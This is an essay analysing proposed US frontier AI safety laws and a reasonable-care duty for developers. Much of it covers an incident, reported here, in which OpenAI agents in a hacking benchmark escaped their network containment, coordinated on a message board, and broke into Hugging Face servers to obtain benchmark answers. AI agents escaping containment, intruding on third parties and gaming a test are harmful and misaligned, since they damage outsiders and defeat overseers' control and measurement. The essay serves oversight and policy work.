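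The bill gives developers neither this immunity nor a safe harbor, and a favorable assessment would not block a negligence claim. The bill also creates no new right to sue them. State attorneys general who opt in could sue for the bill's penalties. This offers some protection if the federal government loses interest in enforcement, as happened with the SEC's cash sweep cases. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the states' cases would have to wait until hers ended, however slowly she pursued it.

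In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. That would displace most of what California, New York and Illinois now require. General laws that don't target AI developers would remain in force, which should include ordinary negligence law.

A state law requiring frontier developers to take reasonable care might survive as well. The three forbidden subjects concern information about safeguards and outside assessment of them, and a duty to have good safeguards is arguably different. Developers would reply that the ban on state "assessment" of their practices prevents an attorney general from judging whether their care was reasonable. The text doesn't settle this, and the answer would matter a great deal if there were still no federal penalty for inadequacy.

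The bill has not come close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan showed no further action as of September. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) suggests that it would compete with many other AI bills if its sponsors reintroduced it.

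### ARI's case for government examiners

ARI would have government judge whether safeguards are adequate and never delegate that decision to private firms, because it affects what the next set of standards should require. Its blueprint treats compliance as a separate, technical matter of comparing a developer's conduct with a published document.

A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's framework on a fixed cycle, drawing on industry practice, government tests and independent research. If one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. The technical requirements could change, but the safety margin could never fall below the previous level. This would address the problem of developers weakening their commitments together. It could also lock in an early mistake, because the regulator could not reduce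 a margin it had set too high.

Government teams would test the models and examine each developer's practices from the outset. ARI takes its model from the Federal Reserve, which keeps permanent teams of supervisors for the largest banks. Private verifiers could help with compliance later, in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. Once the regulator certifies that enough qualified verifiers exist for a type of risk, one that the developer chooses also examines it, alongside the government.
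3. Two verifiers examine the developer. It chooses one, and the government assigns the other.

Even in the last phase, the government would conduct some examinations of every type so that its staff kept their skills. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could depend too heavily on one client, and a review would follow if two examiners' findings differed markedly. These rules resemble those that worked in Gujarat and are much stronger than anything the FRONTIER Act specifies.

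Verifiers would have limited protection from lawsuits while the government was doing the same work, and less once the public depended on them. Passing an examination would never give developers immunity or even a presumption in their favor. The blueprint covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would include the startup that the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier.

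The obvious weakness is staffing. ARI writes that the government can keep enough deep expertise but probably not enough people to examine every developer continuously. Even the claim about expertise is optimistic, given the trouble the EU's AI Office has had building a much smaller team. Permanent access also doesn't guarantee results, as TD Bank's regulators discovered. ARI's answer to ignored findings is severe. When a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, it says development or release should stop until they resolve the dispute. This would give developers a strong reason to respond, but it would also let a mistaken or overcautious examiner halt a project that costs millions of dollars a day, so it would need a fast appeal.

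### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft bill from Anthropic would give the government much less power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico obtained the confidential text and reported on October 16, 2026, that the company had been pitching it to lawmakers. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

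*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, with no license and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Gujarat trial gives good reason to think he is right. A ban on paying for a particular result would not have helped there, because auditors who wanted to keep a client understood what result the plant wanted without it being written into the contract.

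Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe. To stop a model, it would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case independent of the evaluator's findings. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

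*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's fullest reply, a statement by Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft translated proposals Anthropic had already published and did not include everything it wanted. He agreed that the language overriding state laws should be revised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He argued that the power to stop models is substantial enough to need protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers.

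Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is sharply critical of the draft, answered that workplace regulators can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterward. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator is lenient, the department will have little evidence to bring to court.

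| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges adequacy? | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | Government examiners | An evaluator that certifies itself |
| Who sets the standard? | Commerce sets minimum requirements and approves each verifier's methods | The regulator, on a fixed cycle | Commerce cannot set standards |
| Who can stop a model? | Commerce, with court review after a final order | Senior officials for 72 hours, and longer if they go to court | A court, if Commerce asks |
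| What happens to state law? | States lose transparency, audit and incident rules | Developers need not meet state rules that the federal ones match or exceed | States lose frontier AI laws and could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's concern about abuse is legitimate, particularly if ARI is right about how the administration now treats releases. ARI's procedure looks like the best compromise of the three. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This procedure would let the government act in time and have a judge hear the case within weeks.

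### The White House Accord

While Congress considers these plans, the federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. Companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the first deadlines fall that month and in January 2027.

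A company that missed either deadline would not violate any statute. The FTC might be able to treat a broken promise as deceptive if the company had advertised it publicly, and a company may feel pressure to comply if the White House could make trouble for its next release. But that pressure depends on who is president and how he regards the company. The Accord could have a more lasting effect if it leads the companies to adopt specific controls, because a plaintiff or an attorney general could cite those controls as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

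## What the duty would require of a frontier developer

Neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act's current text clearly requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate. A legislature could add that requirement in three sentences. The following clause is only an illustration, based on duties that already apply in other fields:

> A large frontier developer shall adopt, follow and maintain written procedures and safeguards reasonably designed to prevent each of its frontier models from causing or materially contributing to a catastrophe. This duty applies when the developer trains, tests, uses or releases the model, and continues if the model is stolen. The developer shall base the procedures and safeguards on tests of that model and on limits it has justified in writing. It shall monitor whether they work, correct weaknesses promptly, and review them at least once a year and before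 any significant change. It shall also record its decisions, and give a named senior officer the authority, information and technical means to stop the training, testing, use or release of a model if the safeguards do not meet this standard.

The legislature could define "catastrophe" using the figures in the state laws. The clause contains no test score or other technical limit. A developer could violate it without causing or intending harm, and a catastrophe would not by itself prove a violation. The SEC's compliance rule works the same way.

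### Eleven demands

The words "each of its frontier models" oblige the developer to start by identifying the risks of the particular model. Investment advisers must likewise identify their own conflicts of interest before they write a compliance policy. A model that has become much better at hacking needs a different assessment from one that has become much better at biology, so the developer couldn't reuse last year's document for a new model. It must then test for those risks. The precedent is the ICO's criticism of Capita for testing its systems too rarely.

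The requirement to set limits comes from the market access rule, which requires brokers to justify the limits they choose. A developer would choose the test result at which it must strengthen protection, and write down why it chose that point. The safeguards then have to match the results, just as the GDPR requires security measures to suit the risk.

Security for model weights is probably the easiest requirement to make specific, because the FTC and the ICO have spent years criticizing weak passwords, excessive access and slow responses to alarms. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. It notes that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm that other people cause, and argues that AI companies should have a similar responsibility when people misuse their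 models.

The clause covers training, testing and internal use because a model can do harm before any customer has it. The market access rule also covers a broker's own trades, not just its customers' orders. Kierans and colleagues worry that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up research, with less and less human oversight and with regulators unable to see it.

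The precedent for requiring developers to control changes is Knight Capital's incomplete software installation. Such a change might be another round of training, access to a new tool, or a safeguard that staff switch off for an experiment. The duty to monitor and escalate comes from the red-flag cases against supervisors.

A developer must also correct weaknesses and record its decisions. The SEC expects advisers to correct violations promptly, and TD Bank pleaded guilty after leaving known gaps unfixed for years. Kierans and colleagues recommend that companies document the trade-offs they make between risks and the reasons for them. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A developer's record should therefore include evidence against each decision as well as evidence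 for it.

Both SEC rules require a review at least once a year. Annual reviews are too infrequent for companies that release a new model every month or two, so the clause adds a review before any significant change.

The officer's power to stop a release has the weakest precedent. The SEC's rules give compliance officers seniority and require a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls, but they don't expressly let an officer halt the company's business over the chief executive's objection. The officer would also need protection from dismissal, as a mutual fund's compliance officer has. One overcautious officer could hold up an expensive project, so the board could have the power to overrule her in writing. An examiner could then read the board's decision and question its members.

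| Demand | Evidence an examiner would ask for | Clear failure | Disputed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the model's risks | The assessment, earlier drafts and staff comments | Reusing an old assessment after a large gain in hacking ability | Omitting a risk that only a few outside experts find plausible |
| Test for them | Test plans, raw results, and attempts to get around refusals | Testing only a version that refuses dangerous requests | Stopping after two weeks when a longer effort might have found more |
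| Set and justify limits | Written reasons, dated before the results | A limit with no recorded reason | A well-argued limit that half of outside experts think too high |
| Match safeguards to results | A record linking each result to a safeguard, with tests of the safeguard | Passing its own limit and releasing the model unchanged | Choosing to monitor accounts instead of installing a stricter filter |
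| Secure the weights | Access lists, login records, and results of simulated attacks | Hundreds of staff who can copy the weights and have no need to | Security that would stop criminals but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service |
| Cover internal use | A list of internal uses and of what the model may do in each | No assessment until public release | Letting a model write its own monitoring software, with human spot checks |
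| Control changes | Change logs, approvals and later tests | Switching off a safeguard for an experiment and forgetting to restore it | Skipping a full retest after a small update |
| Monitor and escalate | Alerts, response times, and messages between teams | Ignoring repeated alerts that a model has left its test environment | Treating an unclear first alert as a software fault |
| Correct and record | Known weaknesses, deadlines, and reasons for any delay | Leaving a serious weakness open for months to save money | Tolerating a weakness because the repair would disable another safeguard |
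| Review on a schedule | The findings and what changed afterward | No review after a serious incident | A careful review with no outsiders involved |
| Give an officer power to stop | Her terms of appointment, past decisions, and a shutdown drill | An officer who learns of a release from the news | A board that overrules her with written reasons |

An examiner could establish most of the clear failures from the developer's files, without taking a position on any difficult question in AI safety. Disputed cases would require technical staff who could question the developer's reasons.

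### What developers do now

The leading developers already do many of these things in some form. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes under California's law, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It includes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do, and describes mitigations, protection of the weights and the response to incidents. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees its Preparedness Framework, assesses whether safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides a further check.

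For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, according to the institute's two-page summary. The grades call for some caution because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and some of the panelists are prominent critics of the industry. A C also doesn't mean the panel found a company careless. The panel's specific complaints are more useful, because an examiner could check them.

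The panel wanted Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk, and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. The illustrative clause would not require a number. A threshold such as "gives a novice substantial help" could be good enough if the developer explained how it would recognize substantial help clearly enough that two examiners reading the same results would usually agree. Without that explanation, the developer could decide after every test that the help wasn't substantial.

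The panel also found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to its release decisions. If that is right, xAI would fail the requirement to match safeguards to results. The panel told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is in broad use inside the company instead of afterward. Google DeepMind had added internal use to its framework, but the panel could not tell which body there could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The clause would allow an override but require a named officer with real authority and a record of the reasons.

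The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their commitments depend on what competitors did. Unlike the state laws, the clause would require a developer that made such a change to show that its remaining safeguards were reasonably designed to prevent a catastrophe. A framework could then stay fairly short, provided examiners had the full records behind it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California must decide early how detailed the published frameworks should be.

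The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran a wide range of tests. One of those tests went badly wrong about five weeks after the panel stopped collecting evidence.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards so that refusals would not obscure the agents' hacking ability. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. They escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the benchmark, and broke in to get them.

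The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the benchmark or a related one. Most of the actions failed, and the agents ran every destructive command they sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

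| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in a training run reach the internet through the package service. Around this time an internal team notices some forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents are using the service as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | After the service crashes, staff find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it. |
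| July 7 | Cyber tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

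OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in, and a week from the last, to discover that its own models were responsible. In the meantime, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, as its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This gave the team too much credit. The July 19 alert concerned separate activity aimed at OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face only after investigating it and comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face.

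### Judging OpenAI's conduct by the clause

OpenAI could argue, though weakly, that its safeguards were good enough for the dangers the clause covers because the breach was far from a catastrophe. The network controls that failed were also meant to keep the agents from reaching any hospital or power company on the internet. A legislature could remove the doubt by naming loss of control over a model as a risk that the safeguards must address.

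OpenAI failed most clearly at monitoring and escalation. By June 27 its staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using the package service to communicate and move through the network, but the run continued. By July 5 they knew of the administrator-level compromise. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

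OpenAI's best defense is that the agents escaped in July through another previously unknown flaw, which reasonable care does not require a company to foresee. But OpenAI had just learned that its agents could find such flaws in this service, and it still relied heavily on the service to keep them off the internet. A second, independent barrier would have helped no matter which flaw they found next, as an automatic capital limit would have at Knight. So the safeguards did not match what OpenAI already knew about its models.

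OpenAI has since begun to require two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, and on July 20 it cut the research environment's access to the package service. These changes suggest that stronger isolation was feasible, though OpenAI admits that the new controls slow its research. American evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. That rule need not bind an examiner, but the records from June 27 to July 7 would be better evidence than the later changes.

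The warnings also failed to reach the right people. When the tests resumed, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen it around May 26 and the on-call staff had found it in June. Commonwealth's Finance and Compliance departments had a similar problem.

OpenAI reports that a monitoring system it now uses, which reads the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is an easy test to pass, because OpenAI had already studied the incident. But OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning when staff used them for coding and hadn't extended this to most research work, so it would be hard to argue that the precaution was unknown or impractical.

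OpenAI met some of the demands. The clause requires testing for hacking ability, and turning off refusals is a sensible way to do that if the containment is strong. Once OpenAI recognized the problem, it stopped the tests, preserved evidence, rebuilt the affected systems, and told the public within a day of connecting its agents to the breach. By July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage. It has also adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a good correction, and a similar rule on June 27 might have prevented the breach.

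The choice of benchmark tasks is more debatable. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, apparently because agents that could not solve a problem honestly looked for another way. Removing them would probably have reduced the risk, but before the breach a competent tester could reasonably have kept them, since a task that no model has solved may still help measure the next model.

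Public facts do not show whether OpenAI had properly assessed this model's risks beforehand, set suitable limits on its internal use, tested the rebuilt service before restarting, or kept the weights secure. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and an examiner would want to know whether any of them could have been used to reach the weights.

It is also unclear who had the authority to keep the tests stopped after July 5. OpenAI's plan includes clarifying who may pause an activity or approve restarting it, which suggests that this had not been clear enough. The technical means of stopping tests were also weak. On July 19, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns, and the company is now building tools to stop a whole type of test at once. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced an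 AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, citing the breach. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models, which would support an officer's authority but could not ensure that she heard about the problem.

OpenAI commissioned two outside organizations that study dangerous AI behavior, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the models did. Judging how careful the company was would also require interviewing the people who let the run continue on June 27 and restarted the tests on July 7. METR has itself urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

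Existing criminal law fits the breach poorly. The main offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the primary federal hacking law, require knowing or intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the act and compared the breach to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped and disrupted the early internet in 1988, but Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. The clause would not require intent, so an attorney general could have acted after the July 5 compromise, before the agents touched Hugging Face's production systems, if she had known about it.

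### A release with ambiguous test results

The prototype that did most of the hacking was never meant for release, but examiners would more often have to judge ordinary commercial decisions. Suppose a developer requires a second filter on biology questions for any model that raises novices' success rate on a laboratory-planning test by at least 20 percentage points. The developer gives the test to two groups of 80 novices. In the group with only the internet, 24 people succeed (30 percent), and in the group with the model, 36 do (45 percent).

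The measured gain is 15 points, below the limit. But with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 30 points. The second filter would take six weeks to build and test, and a competitor launched a similar model last week. A larger test probably couldn't exclude a gain of 20 points in time, because it would need roughly 700 people in each group if the measured gain stayed at 15.

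The competitor's launch gives the developer reasons both to release quickly and to wait. If the competitor's model already gives novices the same help, a second such model adds less danger. The developer should check this by running the test on the competitor's model, which may have a better filter. But the launch also means that waiting harms the public less, because many people who want such a model can use the competitor's for six weeks. The competitor also gains much of what the developer loses in sales. The competitor's decision to release its model is weak evidence that doing so was safe.

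Hand's formula gives no firm answer either. If the filter avoided $50 million of expected harm a year, as in the earlier example, six weeks without it would add only about $6 million of expected harm, and the delay might easily cost more than that. But if the true gain is near 30 points, the $50 million figure may be much too low.

As a third option, the developer could release the model now but refuse detailed biology questions from everyone except vetted laboratories until the filter is ready. Some legitimate users would go six weeks without good answers to these questions, but the restriction should remove much of the added risk. A developer that never considered this option would have trouble defending its process as reasonable, whether it released the model or waited.

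To defend its decision, the developer would need a file containing at least the following, with dates showing that each item existed before the decision:

- the 20-point limit, the reasons for it, and a plan for an unclear result;
- the full results, including the confidence interval and any objections from staff;
- the test of the rival's model;
- the available options, with a rough estimate of how far each would reduce the risk and what it would cost;
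- the name of the person who decided, and her reasons;
- the signs of misuse that would make the developer restrict or withdraw the model.

Such a file could justify releasing the model with the temporary restriction if tests showed that the restriction worked. An unrestricted release would be much harder to defend, because the developer's own limit is well inside the range of plausible results and a precaution with a fairly small burden was available. The developer would have serious difficulty defending its decision if it had raised the limit to 25 points after seeing the result, without any new evidence.

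The same file could justify waiting six weeks if, for example, testers kept getting around the temporary restriction. Regulators are unlikely to sue a developer for being too careful, and corporate law generally protects directors who make an informed business decision in good faith. The officer who ordered the delay may need the file more than the company does, because her colleagues may want to replace her over the six weeks of lost revenue.

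### When no known safeguard is adequate

A developer could follow careful procedures and still approve a release that it should have refused. Suppose tests show clearly that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer installs the best available filters, but skilled testers get past them in a day. The staff record this honestly, and the responsible officer reads the file and approves the release, reasoning that no other company could have made the model safer. If reasonable care means doing as well as a careful developer can, the officer can argue that the company took reasonable care.

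The clause requires safeguards "reasonably designed" to prevent a catastrophe. Filters that the developer expects to fail within a day hardly fit that description, even if nobody has better ones. The developer would argue that "reasonably" requires only the best available protection. A court could accept either reading, so the legislature should specify which one it intends.

The law could accept the gap and make developers strictly liable for any catastrophe that follows. But it would then allow the release, and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

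Or it could ban any release that leaves an unreasonable risk, as California's SB 1047 and New York's original bill would have done. This would stop the officer in the example. But somebody would have to say how much risk is unreasonable. The attorney general would also normally have to prove that a model was too dangerous, even when there was little evidence, so a developer might benefit from not knowing much about its own model.

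A stricter duty would forbid the developer to proceed without a positive case for safety. Nuclear power and some other dangerous industries use a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Kierans and colleagues think that better classifications of AI risks are making this tool easier to apply to AI. The main advantage of the stricter duty is that uncertainty would count against release. In the example with the 80 novices, the developer would have to either show that the model was safe enough without the second filter or wait. The EU Code of Practice comes fairly close to this by requiring a developer to justify its acceptance of the risk before release.

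The evidence could be very hard to produce. Suppose the case depends on a filter that must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to obtain dangerous instructions. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95 percent confident of this only when

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ < 0.05

which takes about 3,000 attempts. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Even these figures assume that the attempts resemble those of real attackers. A terrorist who finds one method that works can use it repeatedly and share it, so a low average failure rate may offer little protection.

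For some models, then, a duty to make a positive case would amount to a ban. The public would lose whatever those models could have done for medicine or science, and developers in countries without the duty might release something similar. Developers could also complete the required documents without properly examining the risks. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a completed safety case. An official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

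Releasing a model in stages could reduce these costs. A developer might first make a positive case for access by 50 vetted laboratories, where misuse is less likely and easier to trace, and use that experience to support a wider release. This works only for steps the developer can reverse, and it cannot recall published weights. The agents in the Hugging Face breach did their damage before any release, so a developer would also need an equally strong case for its containment before testing such a model.

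The stricter duty is easiest to justify for models that could do the worst harm and for irreversible decisions. The ordinary duty of reasonable care could cover the rest. But this split would require a threshold, and a developer that set its own would have a strong incentive to put it just above its next model. A regulator would therefore have to set or approve the threshold, which requires the kind of technical judgment that a general duty was supposed to leave to the developer.
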